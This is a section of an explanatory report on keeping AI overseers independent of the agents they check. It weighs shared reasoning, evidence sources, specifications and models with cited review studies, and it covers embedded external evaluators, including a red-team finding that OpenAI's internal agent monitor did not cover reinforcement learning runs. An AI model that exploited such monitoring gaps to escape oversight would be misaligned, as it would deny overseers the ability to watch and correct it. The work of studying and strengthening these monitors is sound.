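The table records Dung and Mai's judgement of where each technique has a real chance of failing. It contains no measured failure rates, and two techniques vulnerable to the same condition won't necessarily both fail when it occurs. It also leaves out monitoring and safety testing. It is most useful as a list of questions to ask before treating two protections as independent.

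### What an overseer should not share

An overseer that checks agents' daily work may also share their conclusions, the way they found their evidence, their specification or their underlying model. Making the overseer independent in any of these respects has drawbacks.

An overseer that first reads why an agent thinks the pump is approved may simply accept the explanation. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether reviewing in a new session helps. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code and text, each with five planted errors, and was scored on a measure that combines errors found and false alarms. It scored 28.6% in a new session with only the finished work, and 21.7% when it reviewed a second time in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference between that and the new session's score could be chance. Song had first reported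 that the new session was clearly better than the single review, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run with unverifiable records.

Keeping the overseer out of the conversation can also leave it without facts it needs. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted nine defects in each of 47 software designs. Some reviewers saw only the design, and others also saw the conversation in which the developer had agreed on it.

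| Planted defect | Found with the conversation | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| The design omits an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The design contradicts a requirement stated only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The design is faulty on its own terms | 87.5% | 88.4% |

In one example, the developer had asked for commands to expire after 60 seconds, but in the design they expired after five minutes. Nobody could tell from the design alone that this was wrong. The 0.2% is low because Farrag discarded conflicts of this kind that a reader could spot without the conversation. The last row is more informative. It shows that reading the conversation hardly affected how well reviewers found ordinary faults. But the planted conversations recorded what the developer really wanted, so the experiment didn't test reviewers who read a conversation in which the agents had already convinced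 themselves of an error.

A reasonable compromise is to give the overseer the original requirements and evidence but withhold the agents' reasoning until it has formed its own view. The reviewer in *CoWriter*, a writing system described in 2026, similarly sees the document and its stated goal but not the chat history, and it can look up sources itself.

**Retrieval path.** To find a false entry in the company record, an overseer needs another route to the facts, such as the regulator's own register. In the earlier three-agent example, suppose 500 of 10,000 entries in the store are false, and an overseer misreads a correct source one time in ten. If it checks every entry against the store itself, it raises about 950 objections, all of them misreadings, and finds none of the 500 errors. If it uses a separate source that is also wrong 5% of the time, it finds about 430 of the errors but also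 raises about 1,380 false alarms. Someone then has to investigate about four objections for every real error, which may be worth the money for regulatory approvals but not for the number of pumps in stock.

**Specification.** An overseer that applies the company's own definition of "home use" can't tell whether the definition is wrong. It has to go back to what the definition was meant to capture, such as the regulator's rule or the customer's request. Rewording the definition isn't enough, just as rewording the instructions did not make Kohli's judges more independent. Honest readings of the regulator's rule may differ, so many of the overseer's objections will be about interpretation, and the company needs someone with the authority to settle them. Giving the overseer no specification at all would be worse, because it could then find only faults that are visible in the document itself.

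Using a different model for the overseer often means using a weaker one. Hossain and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how this affects errors and reviews. Suppose an agent runs on one of the three leading models and is wrong 8% of the time. An overseer that runs on another of them shares the agent's error in about 4.8% of decisions and disagrees with the agent in about 6.5%. A small open-weight overseer has a correlation of only 0.07 with the leading models, so it shares the error in about 3.6% of decisions, but it disagrees in about 35%. If a person settles every disagreement correctly, the weaker overseer prevents about 12 more errors per 1,000 decisions but requires about 280 more reviews. For most purposes the extra reviews are not worthwhile, though they may be for decisions that could injure patients.

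Extra stages of review by the same model may be a poor use of money. Farrag also tested a five-stage review with several roles. Without the conversation, this review took an average of 9.4 minutes per design and found 44.9% of the planted defects, while a single reviewer found 50.4% in about a fifth of the time. Three separate single reviews together found 54.4% in 5.8 minutes, but gave the developer about 69 findings to read, including duplicates.

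Outside evaluators who work inside a company can find evidence for themselves. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

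In an earlier test with such access, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports that when the testing began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. Adding more AI judges to the monitor would not have exposed this gap, because they would have read the same incomplete records. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The evaluators still depend on the company for access, and if they use its models to search its records, they may miss whatever those models miss.
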